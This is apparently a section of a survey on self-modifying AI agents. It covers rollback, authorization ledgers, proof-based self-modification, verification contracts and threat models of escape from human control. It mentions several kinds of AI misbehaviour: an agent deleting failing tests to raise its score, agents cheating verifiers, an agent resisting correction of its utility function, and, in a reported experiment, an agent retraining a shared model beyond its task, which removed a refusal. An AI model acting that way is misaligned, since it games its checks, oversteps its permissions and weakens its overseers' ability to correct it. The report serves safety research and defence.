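| Part | What version 12 did | After the owner restores the code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Added a routine that answers bug reports | The routine is gone |
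| Configuration | Raised a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds | The limit is still 60 |
| Memory | Converted its notes to a new format | Version 11 can't read the notes |
| Running processes | Started a background job | The job keeps running version 12's code |
| Permissions | Received a key to the release server | The key still works |
| Outside world | Closed 40 bug reports | The reports stay closed |

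*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers test the rollback procedure itself. Besides the old configuration, rollback may require matching versions of tools and outside services, and steps for converting the agent's memory back. Restoring a saved copy of the memory is simpler than converting it, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since the copy was made.

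Restoring one component to an earlier version can also cause problems if other components now depend on the newer one.

Tools such as CRIU and DMTCP can save and restore running processes, and DeltaBox does this for the files and processes in an agent's sandbox. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that also restores the agent's context, the text the model sees as it works. If the system restored only the files, the model would still read that it had fixed a bug, even though the fix was gone. AgentRewind keeps a separate record of the abandoned attempts so the agent can use what it learned from them.

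### Saved copies and reconstructed ones

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) measures how well an undo works with and without a saved copy. It defines recoverability as how easily a system can undo a bad change, which depends on whether the undo needs a new approval and how much of the old behaviour returns.

Their test agent handled airline bookings, and the changes were edits to its prompt. They ran the same tasks before making each change and after undoing it, and counted how many had the same outcome. The agent behaves partly at random, so only 95% matched even when the prompt hadn't changed. After the researchers restored a saved copy of the prompt, 95% matched again.

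The system also had to write three undos without a saved copy. On the test tasks, 98% of outcomes matched when nothing had changed, and the reconstructed prompts scored 16 points lower on average. The system's own approval gate rejected all three. Without a saved copy, an agent could therefore be stuck with a bad change, because the gate that wrongly approved the change must also approve the repair.

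Wang and Qi let a change take effect without human sign-off only if the system has kept the old version and someone has measured how well the evaluator agrees with a trusted one. Under this rule, their platform can automatically edit prompts, tools and skills but not model weights. They tested recovery only for prompts. Saved copies should be at least as important for weights, since nobody can work out the old weights by reading the new ones.

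### EvoUndo: testing the undo before accepting the change

Restoring an earlier copy of the whole system also erases every good change made since that copy was saved. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to undo one mutation and keep the rest.

Suppose a mutation raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, overwriting the old value. An undo that always writes 30 would work on the harness the agent designed it for, but not on one where the limit had been 45. If the setting had not existed before, the undo should delete it. EvoUndo therefore requires each mutation to come with two small programs. One saves evidence before the change, in this case the old value and whether the setting existed. The other uses that evidence to restore the harness.

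Write s for the state of the harness before the change, m(s) for its state afterwards, w(s) for the saved evidence and u for the recovery program. The requirement is

u(m(s), w(s)) ≃ s

where ≃ means equivalent, ignoring details such as file timestamps. (The full version also gives u a record of any resources, such as network connections, that the mutation opened.) The recovery program must succeed in all of ten development states. It then faces two hidden sets of 20 states, one with ordinary variations and one with unfamiliar structures, and must succeed in at least 19 of each. EvoUndo also compares the harness before and after the mutation, and rejects a candidate that changes something it did not declare.

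These tests compare stored state, such as settings and files, but don't check whether the agent then performs its tasks as it did before. A recovery program that fails in one state out of 20 will also still pass all three tests about a third of the time, if the test states are independent.

Sah and colleagues had a language model write one mutation for each of 600 tasks. Of these mutations, 478 worked as intended, but 197 of the 478 (41%) failed the recovery test. The model then had up to four attempts to repair the recovery part, with the mutation held fixed. The table shows how many of the 197 it repaired under different conditions.

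| Feedback to the model | Basic recovery commands | Extended recovery commands |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the fault | 0 | 180 |
| Exact details of the fault | 38 | 167 |

The basic commands could restore settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests. The extended ones could also restore files, network connections and the order of processing steps. Most of the failures therefore came from a lack of suitable commands, which retrying could not fix. With the extended commands and general feedback, 461 of the 478 useful mutations became recoverable. The exact details made results slightly worse with the extended commands, but this did not happen with a second model.

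A stricter test rejects more good candidates along with the bad ones. On 300 new tasks, raising the number of development states from two to 20 cut the rate of false approvals from 16.8% to zero. The share of tasks that ended with an approved recovery program also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A simpler method did better than EvoUndo where it was available. Sah and colleagues applied a mutation, then a legitimate later change, and tried to undo only the mutation. They compared EvoUndo with two kinds of snapshot, or saved copy:

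| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of the affected parts | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo never succeeded where the snapshot of the affected parts failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where a direct copy is impossible or insufficient, but they have not shown that it does better in those cases. The results in the last column are a problem for both methods, because an agent that keeps improving itself is likely to edit the same parts repeatedly.

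### Old code with old permissions

A rollback can also restore something the owner removed. Suppose version 5 of an agent is allowed to spend up to $100 and send files to an outside server. After it has spent $70, its owner approves version 6, which isn't allowed to send files. Version 6 spends another $10 and then proves faulty. If the owner restores version 5 with its saved credentials, the agent can send files again, and its spending limit may return to the full $100 even though it has already spent $80.

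*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this. A ledger outside the agent records what each version may do. A separate program, called a broker, checks the ledger before allowing any protected action, such as a payment. Restoring old code creates a new version with a new identity, which needs fresh approval. In the example, this would be version 7, with version 5's code but no more authority than version 6 had left, which is $20 and no permission to send files.

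The protocol applies the same principle when a version is replaced or split. The ledger retires the old version and activates its replacement in a single step, so a crash can't leave both able to spend. If a version with $100 splits in two, its successors might get $60 and $40, but not $100 each. Revoking an ancestor's authority also stops all its descendants, even copies that were offline at the time, because the broker checks a version's lineage each time it acts. A descendant can continue only under a new grant from an independent source.

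Zhu and Wang prove that a restored version cannot reuse its old authority, given ten assumptions, including that every protected action passes through the broker and that nobody can rewrite the ledger. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, through each of two interfaces. It also worked with a mutation of the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool. The prototype does not verify who sends a request, so a real deployment would have to add that.

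Fresh approval takes time, which is a drawback in an emergency. An operator could reduce the harm from the delay by restarting the old code immediately without protected permissions and granting them later.

### What sets off a rollback

A crash is the easiest rollback trigger to detect, because a supervising program can check whether a process has stopped. A health check tries a few basic operations, preferably before a new version goes live. Ouroboros uses both, along with the operator's stop command. Crash detection and health checks catch versions that don't run properly, but they miss a version that runs well and skips a permission check.

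Ouroboros normally has models review its changes, but Razzhigaev and colleagues exempt a return to a previously reviewed version. The exemption is sensible when speed matters, and also because a faulty version might have broken the review code.

A falling score can reveal subtler faults, but it is noisy. Suppose an agent that solves half its tasks takes a 60-task test each day, and the system rolls it back if it solves 24 or fewer. Even if the agent never changes, it will score that low on about 8% of days, and the chance of at least one needless rollback in 30 days is about 91%. If the agent's true success rate falls to 40%, each day's test has only a little over a 50% chance of triggering a rollback.

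The score must also be able to fall. Wang and Qi found that one of their platform's model judges, meant to penalise unbalanced training data, returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. They suggest testing a judge by removing the property it is supposed to measure and checking that the score changes.

People can order a rollback for reasons that no test covers, but they must first notice the problem and have a safe version to return to. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that rejecting every candidate does not help if the current version is unsafe. Two language models each tried to repair the same 42 faulty programs. In 14 of the 84 attempts, the model's two proposed repairs both failed the tests. A rule that keeps the current version when no candidate passes left the faulty program running in all 14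 cases. Returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

Rolling back to an accepted version also can't recover work that was never committed, so it would not have helped when Ouroboros lost most of its uncommitted work in the incident described earlier. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how much the rescue mechanism saved. Such a mechanism is useful after an accident, but it could also restore a harmful change that an operator deliberately deleted, unless the supervisor can override the mechanism.

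### Faults that later versions have inherited

A fault may go unnoticed for many versions. Suppose version 10 introduced a string-replacement command that changes every matching string, and someone discovers the fault at version 40. Returning to version 9 would discard every improvement made since. Replacing only the command would keep those improvements, but it would not repair files the command had already damaged. Someone would have to check every edit that versions 10 to 40 made with the command.

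The lineage record shows which versions descend from version 10, but the fault may have spread beyond them. Another branch may have copied the command, or a note in shared memory may recommend it. In the research they surveyed, Chen and colleagues find little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when an agent resumes evolving after a repair. They argue that researchers should keep testing after evolution resumes, because blocking one harmful action does not show that its cause is gone.

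A safe change can become unsafe when the rules around it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied agents that had to check permissions before acting. To save money, some evolved versions stored the result of a check and reused it until the user's own permission record changed. This was safe until the researchers introduced delegated permissions. If Bob's permission depends on Alice's, it should lapse when she loses hers. But Bob's own record stays the same, so the agent reuses the stored result and continues to act for him.

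Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe under the new rules, although all had passed the full set of earlier tests. The original programs, which checked every time, remained correct. A further experiment ran 48 searches using archive code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a system called OpenEvolve. After 100 iterations, 22 of the searches were still choosing an unsafe program. Each of their archives contained a correct program, but the system chose programs by their old scores.

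When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and chose among them by their new scores, none of the 48 chosen programs was unsafe on the main tests. On separately written tests, six were still unsafe, compared with 24 under the old scores. Retesting only the versions that would serve as parents did not make the programs in use any safer.

A rollback target therefore has to pass the current tests, even if it passed every test when it was new. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose choosing an older version that passes them, or pausing the agent if there is none. In their main experiment, this method produced correct programs that still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing. They also found that repairs were more likely to succeed when the model edited the original program instead of the faulty one, though the advantage varied between models.

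### What rollback cannot undo

Even a perfect rollback does not undo what the agent did while the change was live. Wang and Qi ran their booking agent on 50 tasks with and without three changes that their system had approved. Without the changes, 8% of tasks had a different outcome on a second run. With them, the figure was 17 percentage points higher. Some of the outcomes were better and some worse, but customers would have received all of them before anyone restored the old prompt.

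A further action can offset some effects. A company can charge a customer again after a mistaken refund, or send a correction after a wrong email, though the customer may already have acted on the wrong email. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it but can't make people forget any data they have already seen. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises developers to identify irreversible actions before they enable a new version, and to put stricter controls on those actions. For example, the agent might need a person's approval before it deletes the only copy of a file.

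## Proving a change safe before adopting it

Since some harm is permanent, it would be better to know that a change is safe before it takes effect. Tests cover only the cases someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every case, though only for a precisely stated property and under stated assumptions.

### The Gödel machine

The most ambitious proposal for proof-based self-modification is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. Its starting program has two parts. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for changes to the program that it can prove beneficial, and these changes may affect any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

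Proofs start from axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as true. The axioms describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the starting program itself
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- rewards and costs, such as a rule that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11
- the goal, in the form of a utility function
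- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory

A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present time t to the end of the machine's life, T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, recording part of the machine's current state or applying a valid rule of inference, so it can't produce an invalid proof. No one knows in advance which technique will succeed, so the searcher divides its time among them. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique whose probability is at least 2<sup>−i</sup> for up to 2<sup>i</sup>P(w) steps.

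Suppose a technique has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps. It gets only 512 steps in phase 19 but 1,024 in phase 20, so it succeeds in phase 20. By then the search has used at most about 2.1 million steps across all techniques. For a technique with a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the search could take about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as the technique itself, which is far too long to be practical. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after finding a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

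The theorem that the machine must prove before a rewrite is

u(switch at time t<sub>1</sub>) > u(do not switch at time t<sub>1</sub>)

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite it might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but remove the proof searcher, while continuing to search would raise it to 130. The inequality is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching.

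Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, meaning that adopting it now has a higher expected reward than waiting for any alternative the present searcher could find. It need not be the best possible program. The machine can prove that a rewrite meets this standard without calculating either expected reward. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than the rewrite takes.

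The Darwin and Statistical Gödel Machines, described earlier, use tests instead of such proofs.

### A proof does not make the goal safe

Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any utility function that someone can state formally, including a harmful one. Suppose a coding agent's utility is the share of its tests that pass. A rewrite that deletes the failing tests raises this share, so the machine could find a valid proof in favour of the rewrite, and a better proof searcher would only find it sooner.

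The proof also depends on the axioms. Suppose one axiom is that a server backs up every file at night. The machine might then prove that deleting its local copies is harmless. If the backups stopped last month, the proof still follows from the axioms, but deleting the local copies would destroy any files that had not been backed up.

### When an agent has reason to keep its goal

A machine that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent has reason to do so depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's example, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

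Suppose the agent wins 70% of its games, each win is worth 1, and it would win only 5% if it stopped caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which would value the change differently:

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 0.70 | 1.00 |
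| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Realistic | By its current function, allowing for changed behaviour | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that its future self would otherwise play badly.

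Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that agents would choose not to modify their utility functions under some usual assumptions. According to Everitt and colleagues, he showed only that some optimal policy never self-modifies, while their result covers every optimal policy.

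The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function do not depend on the modifications. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it does not prevent tampering with the agent's inputs. For example, the chess agent could keep its goal of winning but alter the chess program to report false wins.

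Preserving a goal is also harmful if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If its designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent would have reason to switch that learning off.

The Gödel machine resembles the realistic agent because it evaluates each rewrite by its current utility function. Agents built around language models do not choose actions by calculating expected utility, and in an evolutionary loop the selection rule determines which versions survive. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that such a loop will preserve a goal.

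### When an improvement weakens later learning

An agent that keeps its goal may still lose the ability to learn reliably, because a change can raise its utility now while weakening the conditions it needs to learn from evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. In their model, the agent makes a change if it can prove an immediate gain, whereas the Gödel machine considers utility over the rest of its life.

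They illustrate the problem with an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A straight line can change sign once, so it can split the numbers at one point. Each extra degree allows one more change of sign. With ten examples, a polynomial of degree nine can match any set of labels, even random ones. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the examples, so an agent that values only fit has no reason to stop, even when a perfect fit is no longer evidence that the polynomial will classify new numbers correctly.

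The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is the degree plus one. Under a standard guarantee of learning, enough examples will very probably lead to a rule close to the best available, whatever distribution the examples come from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that this guarantee still holds when the agent modifies itself if and only if the set of all rules it could reach has a finite VC dimension.

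They propose a Two-Gate rule to maintain it. The new rule must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. Its error on n validation examples must also be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and ε is roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for a chance δ that the validation estimates are off by more than ε. If K is 10, δ is 5% and the formula's unstated constant is 1, then 1,300 examples give an ε of ten percentage points. A change would have to lower the error by more than 20 points. With 130,000 examples, the figure falls to just over two points.

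This large margin lets the agent reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes, because ε covers every rule in the family at once. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so if the error starts at 40%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is three percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

These guarantees require independent examples from a fixed distribution, which an agent in daily use rarely has. The result that an agent will destroy its own guarantee also assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater flexibility. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well in practice. If the agent can modify the gate, the gate needs protection too, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to have fully solved that problem.

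*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same argument to safety training, because the agent also has to learn from people's corrections. A very flexible agent might match 100 examples of correct refusals without becoming any more likely to refuse a new harmful request.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore cannot adopt some beneficial rewrites, because no proof of their benefit exists within its system. It also misses rewrites whose proofs would take too long to find.

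Rice's theorem sets a further limit. It applies to properties of what programs compute, such as never outputting a delete command. If some programs have the property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever output a delete command. Given any program P that outputs nothing, one can write a program Q that runs P and then outputs a delete command. Q outputs the command exactly when P finishes, so a procedure that worked for every such Q would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

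Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only output is the word "refuse" never outputs a delete command. Developers can also restrict candidates to a simpler language, or use a checker that can return no answer. A promotion rule can reject everything that the checker fails to prove safe, though it also rejects some safe programs. Schmidhuber adds that a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events, so the infinite range of cases behind the theorem is mostly irrelevant to it.

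### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs may also need to trust a successor that will make its own proofs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this that is now known as the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is safe. It wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule and also use T. A might reason as follows:

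1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Any action that T proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A can check step 1 by reading B's code, but it must also prove step 2 inside T, which Löb's theorem prevents. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X. Let X be the statement that a certain action is safe. If T could prove step 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

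A could trust B if B used a weaker system than T, but then B's successor would need an even weaker one. A could instead check each of B's actions in advance, but a successor is most useful when it finds actions that A could not foresee. The same difficulty could arise for a Gödel machine if the rewritten machine will also search for proofs and act on them. Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the machine has a proof, but the Löbian obstacle may keep it from finding one.

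Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this with first results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses what to do in every possible situation at once. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But this agent makes all its decisions in one step, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

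Another version chooses one action at a time, and may fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red now, although green both times would pay more. Demski and colleagues get their result for this version by assuming that no such problem arises, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then explore alternatives, and present all their results as preliminary sketches.

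### Contracts that do not depend on the model

A more immediate problem for an agent built around a language model is that nobody has a usable formal description of how the model behaves. The weights and the arithmetic describe it exactly, but nobody knows how to turn billions of numbers into a proof about what the model will write for every prompt. If another company hosts the model, the agent's developers may not even have the weights. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider full verification of such an agent computationally intractable.

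Their system, SEVerA, avoids the problem by checking each output after the model has written it. It wraps every model call in a contract, which states what must be true of the input and the output. The wrapper works like this:

1. Send the model a prompt and receive an output.
2. Check the output against the contract with ordinary code.
3. If it passes, return it. If it fails, tell the model which conditions it broke and try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
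4. If every attempt fails, run the fallback, a simple program that makes no model calls and that a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

The wrapper therefore returns only an output that passed the check or one from the verified fallback. This holds whatever the model's weights are, so further training can't break it.

A separate language model, the planner, proposes these wrappers and combines them into programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that each program meets the user's overall specification for every valid input, and the system rejects the program if the proof fails or takes too long. SEVerA then trains the models inside the accepted programs, if it has access to their weights, and uses the best program's weak results to guide the planner's next proposals. The planner, the verifier and the user's specification stay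 fixed.

In one example, the task is to find an unknown formula f(x) from noisy data. The specification requires f(x) to be at least x<sup>0.8</sup> when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is 1 or more. The verifier rejects the candidate ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, because both could be 0. Another candidate, ax<sup>d</sup>, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, meets the specification for every allowed pair of values. Training can therefore use any of these values, and it produces 1.11x<sup>0.503</sup>, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

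SEVerA can also block some objective hacking. In another task, an agent adds annotations to a program to help a verifier prove it correct. Earlier agents had cheated by changing the program itself, so the contract allows only annotations. The fallback returns the program unchanged, which always satisfies the contract but doesn't help the verifier. With SEVerA's annotations, the verifier proved 97.0% of the programs correct, compared with 86.9% for the best rival system.

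Banerjee and colleagues report no contract violations on any of their four kinds of task, but an agent can follow the rules and still fail its task. On a test of airline customer service, SEVerA completed only 52.6% of the tasks with a small model, though this was more than a rival rule-following agent completed with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A contract for deleting files

Suppose a coding agent has a function that returns a list D of files to delete, and a fixed routine outside the agent then deletes them. The contract on the function is

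inProject(D) and noneProtected(D)

This means every file on the list is inside the project folder and none is on a list of protected files. The fallback returns an empty list, so to prove it correct, the verifier needs an axiom that an empty list satisfies both conditions.

The code behind the function can now evolve. Version 1 lists every file whose name ends in ".tmp", and the verifier proves that its code satisfies the contract. Version 2 uses a language model to pick files that look unused. The model's first list contains an old log file from the project and a notes file from outside it. The wrapper rejects the list and reports that inProject failed. The model's next list contains only the log file, and it passes. Version 3 uses the same model after further training. If the training went badly and the model always listed files outside the project, the function would always return an empty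 list, which would be useless but would still satisfy the contract.

The contract still leaves a lot unchecked:

- Permitted harm. The agent can delete the only copy of an unprotected file inside the project.
- Other routes. If the agent can run shell commands, it can delete files without calling this function. It can also overwrite a file with nothing, which does the same damage.
- Trusted code. If inProject ignores links, a folder that seems to be inside the project may lead to the user's home folder. SEVerA assumes that such checking functions are correct and does not verify them. It also assumes that they always give the same answer for the same input, but files can change between the check and the deletion.
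- Repeated use. Each call may delete only ten files, but 100 calls could empty the project. A contract can cover this if its checker sees the history of earlier calls, as the one in the airline task does.

Versions that each respect their own limits can also do harm together. In an example from Zhu and Wang, one successor of an agent keeps permission to read sensitive data, and another keeps permission to send data to an outside address. Together they can send out the sensitive data, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang's protocol prevents this by requiring a single grant that covers the whole action. Their proofs do not show that a new version behaves like the old one.

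The contract and the list of protected files, like an evaluator, must be outside the loop's control. Otherwise, a candidate could take a file off the list, and later versions could delete that file without breaking the contract.

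## How such a loop could escape human control

In every experiment described so far, the operators could still stop the system at the end. A loop could cause catastrophic harm only if a chain of events led from ordinary rounds of mutation and promotion to damage that people could no longer prevent. Four such chains are plausible enough to examine. They can overlap, but each depends on a different step.

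| Route | How it could lead to catastrophe | Step that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gains speed up further gains | The system outgrows controls designed for a weaker version | Each gain makes the next one at least as large, or quicker |
| Changes outrun review | A harmful change takes effect and later versions build on it | People let changes through without judging them |
| The loop reaches model training | A model without the old one's safe behaviour takes over the agent's work | The agent trains a working model and puts it into use |
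| Variants spread or persist | Selection favours versions that are hard to remove | Variants copy themselves and keep running without people's help |

### Gains that speed up further gains

Suppose the first round of a loop raises an agent's ability by 10 points, and each later gain is r times the one before. After 20 rounds, the total gain is 20 points if r is 0.5, 88 points if r is 0.9, and 573 points if r is 1.1. The total can never pass 10 / (1 − r) if r is below 1, but it grows without limit if r is above 1. How fast ability grows also depends on the length of each round. If the first round takes 30 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the twentieth takes about four days.

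Published agent loops look more like the cases with r below 1. HyperAgents (Zhang et al.) argues that a fixed improver limits how fast a system can improve, but its evolved improvers had lost almost all of their lead after 200 rounds. The language models in these loops usually stay frozen, which limits how much a better harness can add. Testing is also slow and expensive, and an agent that gets better at editing code does not necessarily make the benchmark cheaper to run.

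The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where people and AI agents develop new models together. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks investigating this between August and October 2026. METR's researchers reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

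METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. The result also depends on models that the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

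Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, telling them it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both METR and Anthropic unsure what to make of it.

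An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, responded sceptically. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training. A company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI research agents, which might explain part of the speed-up. If so, the loop would need ever more money as well as better models to keep accelerating.

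A doubled pace also does not show that the process feeds itself. For that, each new model has to speed up research enough to make up for whatever gets harder. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier, which is one sign that this might be happening. But these numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and people may be poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

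Even if the reports are accurate, a large gain in one kind of work can produce a small gain overall. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI does not speed up. Making the coding ten times faster makes them only 1.8 times as fast overall, and no further improvement in coding could make them more than twice as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a model of this kind to examine how much coding speedups can contribute, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. METR's investigators saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks.

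People also still direct the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from METR, as described by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that METR thinks the pace could increase further by default. So the evidence supports AI-assisted acceleration at one company, but a loop that sustains its own acceleration is still a forecast.

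### Changes that arrive faster than anyone can review them

A loop can get beyond human control even without accelerating, if it produces changes faster than people can judge them and people let the changes through anyway. They might do this to keep up with competitors, or because the last hundred changes were harmless.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how the time for checking shrinks as development speeds up. Suppose a full safety assessment takes six weeks and a new model arrives every 24 weeks. The assessors finish 18 weeks before the next model arrives. If development becomes four times as fast, the next model arrives just as the assessment ends. The assessed model has already helped to build the new one, so a fault found then may have affected both generations.

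METR's own work shows how outside review can fall behind. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models that existed on 15 July. The reviewers agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But by the time the review came out on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models. The reviewers knew about later models, which METR covered in a separate study of acceleration, but the public learned about the July models almost four months late.

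The same thing can happen with changes to code. According to Sarma and colleagues, several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code, but they do not systematically report how much of their research AI carries out. Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell how much human attention a typical change receives. A high share of AI-written code does not by itself mean that nobody reviews it. Hope, the long-running Ouroboros agent, wrote nearly all of its own commits, but models reviewed them first.

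Developers can block this route by pausing the loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Such a delay is evidence that a developer can stop for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that developers will keep doing so when the delays are long and a competitor is ahead.

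### From harness code to model training

Editing an agent's harness, the code around its model, does not change the model if its weights are frozen. If the model was trained to refuse certain requests, some of those refusals may survive a bad edit to the code. A loop that can retrain the model may remove them, and the retrained model will then do the agent's later work, including any further self-modification.

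Irregular, a company that tests AI security, showed in September 2026 that an agent can take this step without being asked. Its paper, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, describes controlled experiments with an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and alter. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights.

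The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language called kelp, and it got every held-out test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem. They did not mention training, changing the weights or installing a new model, but they gave the agent access to everything it would need to do so, along with the application's code and a way to test it.

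The agent identified the shared model as the cause of the errors, trained it further, and replaced it with the retrained version. Future copies of the agent would also run on that version. An engineer might have chosen the same repair, since the original model could not handle the language. The repair was risky because it fixed a local problem by changing every service built on the shared model.

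In further tests, Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. Retraining by an agent also removed a refusal the model had learned. A team that reviewed only the application's code could have missed either change.

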